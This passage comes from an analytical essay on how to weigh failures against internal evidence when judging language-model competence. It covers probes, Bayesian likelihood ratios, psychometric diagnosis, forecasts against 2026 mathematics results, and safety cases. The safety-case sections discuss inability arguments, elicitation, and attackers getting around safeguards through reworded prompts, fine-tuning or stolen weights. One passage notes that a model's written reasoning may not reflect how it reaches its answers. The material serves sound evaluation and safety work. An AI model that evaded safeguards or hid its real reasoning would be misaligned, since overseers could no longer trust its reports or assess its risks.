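The probe detected something the model had learned, since it scored only 0.10 on an untrained network. But it tested only whether position could be extracted, and a map also has to represent the streets. Judged by the tests used on Othello-GPT, the shortest-path model passed the first two and did badly on the third.

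### What a map is worth if the model loses its place

Vafa and colleagues can accept every finding about the random-walk model and keep most of their conclusion. By their definition, a model has recovered a map if it can produce every valid route and no others. A model with an accurate internal map does not meet that standard if the map fails to control its output. Their practical point also holds, because an accurate internal map doesn't help a passenger when the model gives impossible directions.

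They also wanted to know whether people could learn about the world from such models, for instance by mapping an unsurveyed city. The internal map is of limited help here, because Beckmann and colleagues had to know when the taxi was at an intersection to compute the average for it, so they needed the real map to find the model's. A scientist with a model of something less well understood than Manhattan would not have the equivalent labels.

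Beckmann and colleagues value the map because it helps people predict and repair failures. It implies that failures will cluster on long rides with distant goals and that training on more of those rides should help. The shortest-path models need a different repair, because strengthening a position signal helps little when the model barely has one. Behavioural scores showed that the random-walk model was the best of the three, but could not show that its remaining errors had a different cause from those of the other two.

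The map also matters if competence means being able to succeed under favourable conditions. On rides like those in its training data, the random-walk model tracks its location and nearly always makes legal moves. Vafa and colleagues went too far when they inferred from this model's incoherent routes that its internal map was incoherent too. But they would have been right to warn against using it to direct taxis, and the reanalysis doesn't change that.

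### A count that does not reach the answer

Language models, too, can contain information that their answers don't reflect. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* reports a test in which five small models had to count the word "apple" in a list that repeated it ten times. Two Qwen models answered correctly. Llama-3.2-1B and the smallest Qwen model answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Yet in all three models that failed, probes could recover the correct count at the layers where the wrong answer appeared.

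The logit lens helps find where such an answer goes wrong by converting the activations at a middle layer into a prediction, as though that layer were the last. In Llama-3.2-3B, the highest-ranked number was 10 just before a block in layer 26 of 28 and 14 just after it. When commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, the same model counted correctly, and the block lowered the wrong answer's score instead of raising it.

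The block clearly helps cause the wrong answer, but it is less clear that a correct count would reach the output without it. The number before the block was also 10 for lists of 11 and 12 apples, so it was right for ten apples partly by luck. In Llama-3.2-1B, the number before the corresponding block was 12 for every list tested from 8 to 15 apples, and switching the block off never produced the right answer. In the larger Llama model, replacing the block's output with a typical value moved the answers closer to the correct counts, to 11 for ten apples and 13 for twelve.

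The probes may also have picked up the length of the prompt instead of a count, because they learned from only 13 prompts and each extra apple made the prompt longer. Datta and colleagues provide separate support from counting letters, where the length of a word doesn't reveal the answer. Over about 100 examples, they found that the last two layers accounted for most of the suppression of the correct count.

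### A map learned from the prompt but not used

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied a different gap between what a model represents and what it can use. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid, took a random walk through it, and recorded the word on each square they visited. They then gave the resulting sequence to four open models. As the sequence got longer, the activations for words on neighbouring squares generally became more alike, until the arrangement of the words inside the model resembled the grid.

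The models could use this arrangement only in narrow circumstances. When the sequence was at the start of their own reply and they only had to continue it, they reliably chose a word from a neighbouring square. They struggled when the same kind of sequence was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The models represented the grid about equally well in both cases, so a poorer map can't explain the difference.

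In a second task, the models saw a few examples of a rule after the walk, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it on the grid, and had to apply the rule to another word. Even on the smallest grid, with 16 words, accuracy was only about 40 per cent. When Lepori and colleagues put the coordinates of every word in the prompt, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so much of the difficulty came from something other than learning the rule. They also found that the activations reflected the grid less faithfully for words in the examples, where the models needed it, than for the same words during the walk.

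Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert because a probe can find it but it plays no causal role in the task. A probe would also give an encouraging result for the random-walk taxi model, but that model's limitation is less serious because it uses its map on every ride and loses track of its location only under strain.

Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Their activations are not public, so Lepori and colleagues asked two Gemini models to describe the structure behind the walk. The models usually recognised a grid of the right size, but the grading did not check whether they had put the words in the right squares. Both models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt included the coordinates.

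## Combining failures and internal evidence into one judgement

The random-walk taxi model makes impossible turns, yet researchers found an accurate map inside it. To reach an overall verdict on such a model, we need some way to weigh one finding against the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, provides one. It starts with the odds that the model is competent and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the model is competent than if it is not:

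new odds = old odds × ratio for the failure × ratio for the internal evidence.

### One failure against one finding

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a competent model slips on 10 per cent of questions, while an incompetent one guesses right on 25 per cent, as it would with four options to choose from. The incompetent model fails the other 75 per cent of the time, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of

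0.10 ÷ 0.75 = 0.13.

If the odds were even before the failure, they are now 7.5 to 1 against competence.

Next, researchers find a representation of the subject inside the model and show that changing it changes the model's answers. If 80 per cent of competent models would show this result but only 10 per cent of incompetent ones would, the ratio is 8. Since 0.13 × 8 is about 1, the finding offsets the failure and the odds are even again.

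A successful probe would be much weaker evidence. If 90 per cent of competent models and 60 per cent of incompetent ones would pass a probing test, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, which leaves the odds at 5 to 1 against. A figure as high as 60 per cent is reasonable because a probe read the taxi's position with an accuracy of 0.91 from a taxi model that had hardly any map.

Now suppose a tester discovers an auxiliary factor, such as a confusing answer format, that makes even a competent model fail 40 per cent of the time. The calculation becomes

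(0.40 ÷ 0.75) × 8 = 4.3,

so even odds turn into about 4 to 1 in favour of competence. The format might also spoil some of the incompetent model's lucky guesses. If it cut them from 25 to 10 per cent, the odds would be 3.6 to 1, which is not very different.

The ratio of 8 is the least well-supported number here, because there is rarely a set of models that everybody agrees are competent or incompetent, so nobody can measure how often each sort would pass an intervention test. Someone who thinks that incompetent models would pass 40 per cent of the time would use a ratio of 2, which puts the odds after an unexcused failure at nearly 4 to 1 against. The calculation is more useful for finding which assumption two people disagree about than for producing an exact probability.

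Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the failure and the internal finding are unrelated, apart from both depending on whether the model is competent. This assumption fails for CLIP's finance neuron, because the same connection between words and things produces both the ability and the error. Then we have to estimate how probable the two findings are together.

### Slip and guess rates

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities with tests, have used slip and guess rates for decades. Their basic tool for this purpose is the DINA model, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024), which uses it on physics tests, explains how it works. A table called a Q-matrix lists the skills that each question requires. Students who have all of those skills should get the question right, and students who lack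 even one should get it wrong. Slips and lucky guesses account for the exceptions. *Cognitive Diagnosis with Explicit Student Vector Estimation and Unsupervised Question Matrix Learning* (2022) defines the two rates as

*s* = *P*(wrong answer, given every required skill),

*g* = *P*(right answer, given that a skill is missing).

A wrong answer has a likelihood ratio of *s* ÷ (1 − *g*), and a right answer has a likelihood ratio of (1 − *s*) ÷ *g*. With the rates used above, a right answer moves even odds to 3.6 to 1 in favour of competence. Neither a single success nor a single failure is conclusive, which agrees with van Duijn and colleagues' warning about tests of language models. *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2022) notes that analysts usually assume 1 − *s* is greater than *g*. If the two were equal, both ratios would be 1 and the question would be useless as a test.

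The "and" in the name matters when a question needs more than one skill. Suppose a word problem requires arithmetic and careful reading, and a model has an even chance of having each skill, independently. If the problem required only arithmetic, a wrong answer would lower the probability that the model can do arithmetic from 50 to 12 per cent. Because poor reading could also explain the error, the probability falls only to 36 per cent. A tester who overlooks the reading requirement will therefore underestimate the model's arithmetic, and according to the physics study, mistakes in the Q-matrix can produce wrong diagnoses. People make the same mistake informally when they treat miscounting the Rs in "strawberry" as purely a failure of counting.

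Psychometricians can estimate the slip and guess rates instead of assuming them if they have enough answers from enough students. Researchers have begun to do the same with language models. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the DINA model to benchmark questions, and *From Scores to Skills* (2025) uses related methods to assess financial language models on separate skills instead of giving each a single score.

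### Searching for failures and features

The calculation so far assumes that somebody picked the question without knowing how the model would answer. Suppose instead that a model errs on only 1 per cent of prompts and a critic tries 500 of them. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3 per cent.

A model that gets three quarters of the prompts wrong is also practically certain to fail at least once. The critic's discovery of a failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind. The full results would settle the matter, since the better model should make about 5 mistakes and the worse one about 375.

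Successes have the same problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that, in AI for mathematics, "successes are announced and failures are not." They call the announced successes a numerator without a denominator. Their remedy is to fix a list of unsolved problems in advance, give every model the same budget and report every result.

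Researchers who look inside models can also search until they find something. If each neuron in an incompetent network had a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking like a detector for something meaningful, a researcher who inspected 5,000 neurons would have a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one. The true rate could be higher, because Szegedy and colleagues found that pictures which excited random mixtures of neurons seemed to share a theme. The search for rule-following neurons in Othello-GPT is more convincing partly because it gives the number found out of a total, 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. Testing a hand-picked feature on new inputs, or by intervention, also helps, as long as researchers decide beforehand what would count as success.

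### Repeated failures with one cause

How strongly three failures count against competence depends on whether they are independent. If they are, the ratio of 0.13 applies three times, and even odds become about 420 to 1 against competence. But if one auxiliary factor caused all three, the second and third were likely to follow the first whether or not the model is competent. The odds against competence should then stay near 7.5 to 1, or be lower once we allow for the factor.

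Many failures can be evidence of a single fact. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues describe how language models kept giving this answer when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash, or that the surgeon was male. Fifty such variations might produce 50 failures, but they would mostly show that the familiar answer overrides the details. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to the mistake people make when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though it was Noah. Four chatbots that all recommend walking to the car wash may not be four independent pieces of evidence either, since their makers train them in similar ways on similar text.

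Internal evidence can also be redundant. Each layer of a language model adds to what earlier layers have computed, so probes that succeed at ten neighbouring layers may all be detecting the same information. A probe, an intervention and a prediction about new inputs together provide stronger evidence than ten such probes because they could fail for different reasons.

### Verdicts narrower than yes or no

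The examples above treat a model as either competent or not, which keeps the arithmetic simple but doesn't fit most of the models in this dispute. The random-walk taxi model has a map but makes errors on some long trips, so either label would be misleading. A better verdict gives the range of inputs, the success rate and the cause of the errors. This model nearly always makes legal moves on ordinary rides, but it makes an illegal move on 8.5 per cent of long trips, mostly when its position signal is weak.

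Part of the difficulty is deciding what the competence includes, which Grzankowski and colleagues call the specificity problem. For example, people often feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts a belief. If a theory counts that discomfort as part of belief, a system without it has no beliefs, while on a very loose theory even a chess computer has them. Evidence about the system can't settle which theory to use, so two people may agree on every finding and still reach opposite verdicts.

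Psychometricians have refined how they judge competence. The DINA model replaces one overall score with a yes-or-no judgement for each skill, and partial-mastery models let a student have a skill to some degree.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reaches this narrower sort of verdict, concluding that the models it tested "know locally" but "forget globally". They can judge a single inference but don't reliably apply that ability while writing a long proof. The researchers had models write logical proofs, then showed them the faulty inferences from those proofs. The models recognised every one as an error, and their average difficulty ratings were all below 2 on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard). A model that objected to everything would also have caught every error, but these models gave suitable counterexamples, which is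 much harder to do without assessing the inference.

Another approach is to sort individual answers by what a probe finds. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), models judged whether proposed answers to planning questions were valid, and a linear probe predicted their validity from the models' internal states. The probe was right and the model wrong in 32 per cent of cases, which the study calls externalization failures. Both were wrong in another 18 per cent.

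The 32 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks that the models had the right answer inside them in most of the cases they got wrong, because a probe that tossed a coin would be right in half of those cases, or 25 per cent of the total. The evidence is much better for one task, on which the probe was 88 per cent accurate and externalization failures made up 45 per cent of the cases. Together, these figures imply that the probe was right in at least 79 per cent of the cases the models got wrong on that task. A judgement about that task alone is therefore better supported than one about planning in general.

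### From present failures to lasting limits

Some researchers conclude from a model's failures that its successors will fail too. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) argues that language models state correct principles without reliably applying them, and attributes this "computational split-brain syndrome" to their architecture. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, also describes the most widespread failures as usually intrinsic to the architecture.

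A failure on its own is very little evidence that a model could never learn a skill. A model that has not learned it yet would fail at about the same rate, so the likelihood ratio between "not yet" and "never" is close to 1. Finding the same failure in many models doesn't help much, because they share training methods, data and an architecture. Better evidence would be a mathematical proof of a limit, or a skill that models still lack after a great deal of suitable training. The convolutional networks that could not learn "same or different" from a million examples came closer to that standard.

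In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute bases an argument on the persistence of unhumanlike failures, which "have not gone away as these systems have progressed". In people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar ones, but a model can do advanced mathematics and then fail at something elementary. This unevenness is commonly called "jagged intelligence". In one of Mitchell's examples, somebody picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because small kiwis still count, but irrelevant remarks like this made several models do much worse. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing".

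Persistence is the right thing to look for, but one failure that persists is different from a series of new ones. The strongest models now mostly handle arithmetic problems that contain distracting remarks, and people have moved on to other questions, such as the one about the car wash. Since thousands of people search every new model for silly mistakes, they would find some even if the error rate were falling quickly. To show that the problem persists, someone has to give successive models the same kind of test. When Wu and colleagues did this with requests that can't be carried out, newer models declined somewhat more of them but still went along with about half.

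Mitchell infers from the jaggedness that whatever world models these systems have "are not like ours". Strange errors are fairly good evidence for this claim about how the systems work, since a system that represented the world as people do should make more of the mistakes people make. But the errors don't show that the systems lack competence, because a system can work differently from people and still be competent, as a network that adds by rotating a circle does.

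In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati suggested that the unevenness arises because reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to matching. On this account, a model's written steps make a useful continuation more likely, much as muttering related words can help a person remember a name, but they don't record a line of reasoning. Training on mathematics and code gives the model many examples of good steps and also gives a clear signal of which attempts worked, because a computer can check the results.

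Kambhampati's group found that replacing a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not worsen its performance on a formal reasoning task. This is strong evidence against treating the steps as a faithful record of how the model reaches its answers, but weaker evidence that it retrieves them, because a model could reason in its activations and write down something else.

### What later successes would show

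Kaj Sotala's 2025 post, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, gives a careful version of the argument from failure. Sotala asked several models for the shortest solution to a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three gaps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made pieces vanish and reappear, the other models moved pieces diagonally, and GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum when 15 were enough. But when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm, then wrote a program that found the 15-move solution.

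Sotala expected that language models could learn every one of these tasks with a little training, but worried that their existing training had not carried over to something so simple. A general intelligence has to notice when a problem is new, and these models seemed to apply the nearest familiar pattern. Sotala therefore wrote that later successes on the same tasks would be "zero evidence" that models were approaching general intelligence.

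The likelihood ratio supports part of this argument. Once a puzzle is public, companies can train on it, so a later model will probably solve it whether or not its general ability has improved. But an argument that counts failures as strong evidence and successes as none can't be refuted unless it also names something that would count against it. Sotala did say that it would be a reason to reconsider if larger models started to generalise better again at the old rate. Sotala also predicted that models would keep improving on benchmarks and on tasks with checkable answers, while "failing to produce much in the way of novel results" or to generalise outside those domains.

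One reader of the post solved the puzzle by hand using only text, and kept losing track of the pieces. The same reader found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could solve it by writing a search program. After discussion in the comments, Sotala's confidence that reasoning models would not change the overall picture fell from about 70 per cent to 30 per cent at most.

### The record to late 2026

Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of Sotala's prediction, because no company can train a model on answers that nobody has found. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 per cent were fully solved and another 27 per cent were solved in special cases. Of the 372, 42 per cent had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One of the checked results shows that the zeros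 of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are spaced, can't lie in a region that mathematicians had been unable to rule out.

In November Levent Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which specifies where those zeros lie. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled it, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs checked its validity. These checks don't depend on how the proof was found, so doubts about whether AI "really" reasons don't affect them.

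By then, models had also largely solved FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers run by the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI's (量子位) *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026) reports that the best score on its hardest part, Tier 4, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Between those dates, an audit corrected 12 of the 50 original problems and removed 7, so errors in the test may have caused some of the early failures.

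Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Several of the predictions about mathematics were far too pessimistic:

| Prediction | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers: AI will solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 (median) | 2024 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
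| Sotala: models will produce few novel results | 2025 | Results on 372 open problems, October 2026 |
| Epoch AI: some Tier 4 problems may resist AI for decades | 2025 | AI had solved all of them by September 2026 |
| Todd: 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 2025 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |

Todd had also given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027. One reason was that Todd expected solving hard problems with known answers to be quite different from having new insights. This distinction was a poor guide to how quickly the second ability would follow the first, though it sounds sensible and many sceptics made it.

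Only Sotala's prediction came directly from odd failures. The others came from low scores, past trends or general expectations, so the table is not a clean test of reasoning from failures. Forecasters were also not always so far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers predictions for a single year, and most of the median forecasts were fairly close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. Low scores seem to be a reasonable guide to progress over the next year, but a bad one over thirty years.

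Inferring too much from successes has also led to bad predictions. Mitchell recalls that Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training radiologists, but ten years later there is a shortage of them. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as most forecasters predicted.

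### What the record refutes

The proofs refute the claim that systems built on language models can't produce important new mathematics. One success would have been enough, and there are now hundreds. The proofs also refute Sotala's expectation of few novel results, at least in mathematics. They are hard to reconcile with Zhang's view that these models lack what principled, step-by-step reasoning requires, because a proof of that length contains an enormous number of steps, and the checkers would have rejected it if any step had been invalid.

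The software around a model clearly helps, but GPT-6 Astra does well on research problems without such software. Kambhampati and Mitchell both point out that many successful systems use ordinary programs to guide a model and check its output, and one could defend the older view by crediting those programs. In First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems chosen in advance, expert reviewers found that Astra solved 7 of 10 problems without such help, at a cost of $36. ProofCouncil, a system that runs Astra many times, solved 9 at a cost of $1,888. First Proof also penalised wrong answers, so guessing would not have helped.

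The record is weaker evidence of reliability. OpenAI's model worked on about 4,000 open problems to get its 372 results, and fully solved roughly 6 per cent of the problems. On the 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, with a limit of $300 each, GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent and the other four models solved none. These rates show how unrepresentative the announced successes are, though failing to solve a problem that has defeated mathematicians for decades is not a sign of incompetence.

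Jagged intelligence is still consistent with all of this evidence, and may even look more striking because of it. A model that can settle a famous conjecture but gives bad advice about a car wash is more uneven than one that fails at both. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee finds unevenness between fields as well. Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. These gaps are small, though, and they concern which model is best at difficult work. Mitchell's point was that a model can excel at difficult work and still fail at something easy, and nothing in the mathematical record contradicts that.

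Approximate retrieval is harder to assess because Kambhampati has not said what it rules out. If it means that a model can only reproduce solutions close to ones in its training data, the new proofs are strong evidence against it. If it also covers combining known methods into a proof that nobody had found, it fits the evidence quite well. OpenAI's paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But human mathematicians also often work by combining known methods. In this broader sense, approximate retrieval no longer implies any particular limit on what a model can do. Kambhampati could make the idea testable by naming a problem that approximate retrieval should not be able to solve, before a model tries it.

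## Using the judgement in a safety case

Someone who has judged a model's competence may still have to decide whether it is safe to use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power set out the reasons for such a decision in a safety case, and AI developers have begun to do the same. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

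*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot do X". Evidence consists of established facts, such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The paper lists seven families of evidence, including evidence about a model's internal mechanisms. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are doubts that would undo a step in the argument if true.

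### The burden of proof reverses

Some safety cases depend on a model doing a task reliably. A hospital that uses a model to read prescriptions, for example, needs it to read nearly all of them correctly. In other cases, called inability arguments, the developer argues that a model is safe to release with respect to some kind of attack because it can't help anyone carry it out. The developer has to show competence in the first kind of case and incompetence in the second, so the same evidence can support one and weaken the other.

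If a company wanted to use the random-walk taxi model to direct real taxis, its illegal moves would still be a problem even though its internal map is accurate. But if a security plan assumed the model could not find its way around Manhattan, the illegal moves would support that assumption and the map would be a reason to doubt it. Researchers have already repaired most of the faulty long trips by strengthening the model's position signal, so someone else might be able to do the same.

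The value of an excuse changes in the same way. If a model fails because of a confusing answer format, a hospital whose software uses that format still gets wrong answers. The excuse helps the hospital only if someone changes the format and retests the model. In an inability argument, the same excuse is a defeater, because a malicious user can also change the format. Millière and Rathkopf complained that researchers take bad scores at face value. Doing so is prudent when safety depends on the model performing well, but dangerous when safety depends on the model being unable to do something.

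### How many clean tests a reliability claim needs

If a model fails with probability *p* on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The chance that a model with failure rate *p* passes *n* independent tests falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This gives the rule of three, which states that if *n* independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For example, 3,000 clean tests support a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all.

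A single failure in the 3,000 tests, however silly, raises the upper limit from 0.10 to about 0.16 per cent. A developer who had promised 0.1 per cent would need more than 1,700 further tests without a failure to support the promise again. If the developer instead retrained the model to fix the mistake, the count would strictly have to restart from zero, because the earlier tests were of a different model.

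The rule also assumes that the tests resemble the model's actual use and that the graders notice every failure. Independence between tests is often the hardest condition to meet. Models tend to succeed or fail consistently on each of METR's tasks, so repeating a task provides little new information. Ten runs without a failure on each of 300 tasks make 3,000 tests, but they support an upper limit on the failure rate for new tasks that is closer to 1 per cent than to 0.1 per cent.

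*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates that the most critical systems need. If the target is one failure in a billion, the rule of three requires three billion tests without a failure, which would take about 95 years at one test per second.

Long tasks also raise the standard for each step. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently, completes 100 steps without a mistake only

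0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37 per cent

of the time. To complete 99 per cent of such tasks it needs to be right on 99.99 per cent of steps, and a tester needs about 30,000 clean steps to support that figure. Correcting mistakes along the way helps a lot. If a checker catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, the error rate per step falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent, and the model completes 90 per cent of the tasks.

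But steps are often not independent, since earlier mistakes can lead to later ones. Testing whole tasks avoids this problem. If a model completes 300 tasks of 100 steps each without a failure, the result supports a failure rate below 1 per cent per task, whether or not the steps are independent. This takes the same 30,000 steps, so a tester who can run whole tasks has little reason to calculate from single steps.

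### The "possibly perfect" argument

Even a long clean record supports only a limited prediction. A run of 3,000 clean tests barely rules out a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, and at that rate the chance of another 3,000 uses without a failure would be 5 per cent. Yet regulators certify aircraft software that has to work for far longer than anyone could test it.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation of why this can be reasonable. Certifiers study the requirements, the design and the code as well as test results. This work doesn't measure a failure rate, but it can make them more confident that the software contains no faults of the kind that matter. If *p* is the probability that it is free of such faults, and *q* is the chance that faulty software fails on any one use, then

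*P*(no failure in *n* uses) = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks as *n* grows, but the first doesn't depend on *n*. If *p* is 0.99, the software has at least a 99 per cent chance of never failing.

Testing and analysis support each other. Suppose certifiers are 90 per cent confident that a program has no faults, and that a faulty version would fail once in 1,000 uses. A faulty version would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests, so a clean result raises their confidence to 99.5 per cent. If a faulty version would fail only once in a million uses, the same tests would hardly change their confidence. Nobody knows how often a faulty version would fail, so Rushby and colleagues make a worst-case assumption about it, which keeps their predictions cautious.

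Rushby and colleagues applied this to airliners. The Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights by 2014, while there might be only about 1,000 flight tests before certification. Those tests can't support a prediction for the lifetime of a whole fleet, but they may support one for the first six months of a few aircraft. If those months pass without a failure, they support a prediction for the next six months of a larger fleet. They presented this as a theory that still needed testing. For instance, they proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 approved programs would ever fail, so the value of *p* depends heavily on expert judgement.

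Evidence about a neural network's internals could in principle support a safety case in the way that studying the code does for ordinary software. If researchers showed that Othello-GPT's local rules were complete and that nothing could override them, they could be confident about untested games. But the model has known faults late in the game.

Most neural networks have the same problem. When testers already know that a model makes relevant mistakes, *p* is zero and the formula reduces to

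(1 − *q*)ⁿ,

which is what testing alone would give. Narrowing the claim to faults that could cause a particular kind of harm might help, but researchers would still have to rule out every such fault. For many tasks they also lack an exact specification to check against, because nobody can write down what makes every possible photograph a picture of a cat. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the thorough understanding that this kind of assurance requires infeasible for machine learning.

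The argument works better for a simple program that guards against the model's mistakes. Littlewood and Rushby first developed it for systems with two channels, one of them simple enough to be "possibly perfect". A hospital could, for instance, add a short program that blocks any dose above a fixed limit. If the model suggests a dangerous dose 0.1 per cent of the time, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the guard has a fault, the chance of a dangerous dose getting past both is at most

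0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000.

This assumes that the guard's faults are unrelated to the model's mistakes and that a short program can recognise the danger. A fixed limit can block an overdose, but it can't detect that a summary of a patient's history omits an allergy.

### Strange errors

A failure rate measures how often a model is wrong, but not what its mistakes are like. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 judgements and a medical AI that is right in 990. They argue that the AI's better record doesn't by itself mean we should believe it when the two disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. They borrow the philosopher Paul Humphreys's example of a man called Roger, who is nearly always right about whether a picture shows a cube but occasionally calls a cube something like a hippopotamus.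 After a mistake like that, we would doubt that Roger's other answers were well founded.

A strange error occurs when a change in the input that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant leads a model to give an answer that would strike them as radically wrong if they knew the right one. Adversarial examples can cause strange errors, but the errors can also occur without an attacker. ImageNet-A, for instance, is a collection of natural photographs that researchers selected because classifiers make radical mistakes on them.

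Strange errors can make a more accurate system more harmful than a less accurate one. Suppose that, in 1,000 judgements, the oncologist makes 50 mistakes that each do one unit of harm, for a total of 50 units. The AI makes only 10 mistakes, but eight do one unit of harm and two do 30, for a total of 68.

This calculation partly answers Rathkopf and Heinrichs by showing that numbers can include how bad each mistake is. But people can only estimate the frequency and harm of the kinds of mistake they have thought of. They can anticipate human mistakes more easily because they make similar ones themselves. It is much harder for them to predict which wrong answers a model will treat as close to the right one. A strange error in testing therefore deserves more attention than its share of the failures suggests, because it may reveal a danger missing from the calculation.

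Humphreys suggested accepting only models whose answers are always within a set distance of the truth. Rathkopf and Heinrichs like the idea but object that a sample of tests can't establish what a model will do on every input, and that the rule might exclude an accurate model with rare strange errors in favour of a less accurate one without them.

In a safety case, a model's internal structure can suggest which inputs might cause a strange error, as CLIP's finance neuron did, though it doesn't make the error acceptable. Testers can then include such inputs in their tests or keep the model away from them.

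### Failures after a serious effort to succeed

In an inability argument, failed tests are reassuring only if the testers tried hard to make the model succeed. This effort, called elicitation, can include rewording the prompt, giving the model tools or more room to work, allowing many attempts and fine-tuning the model on the task. In the number comparisons, a tester who skipped the fine-tuning would have thought the models could do little better than guess.

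A refusal is also weak evidence of inability. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should test both a version of each model without safeguards, which answers every request, and the version the public will use. Attackers may get around the safeguards with cleverly worded prompts or fine-tuning, or may steal the model's weights. Bowen and colleagues surveyed companies' safety reports and found that both versions were rarely tested. Meta's public statement on chemical, biological and similar risks from Llama 3.1 did not make clear which version it had tested.

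If the model fails at a dangerous task without safeguards, the developer has some support for an inability argument. If only the public version fails, safety depends on the safeguards working reliably. The burden of proof then reverses again, and every harmful request that gets through counts against the developer. Even failures without safeguards show only what the testers could get the model to do, and Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that testers can't always bring out a model's full capabilities.

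A small number of failures isn't enough to show that a model can't do a task. If a model fails at all of 50 independent attempts, its success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, by the rule of three. An attacker who made another 50 attempts at that rate would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate is particularly poor reassurance when attackers can check whether an attempt has worked.

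Signs of relevant internal structure are a defeater because they suggest that better elicitation might work. If a model gives wrong answers but a probe can read the correct ones from its activations, a little fine-tuning may be enough to make the model output them. But a probe can also mislead, as it did with the shortest-path taxi model. The right response is therefore to try harder to elicit the ability before relying on the failures. An intervention that shows the model using the structure is a more serious defeater, because the model then already has part of a working method.

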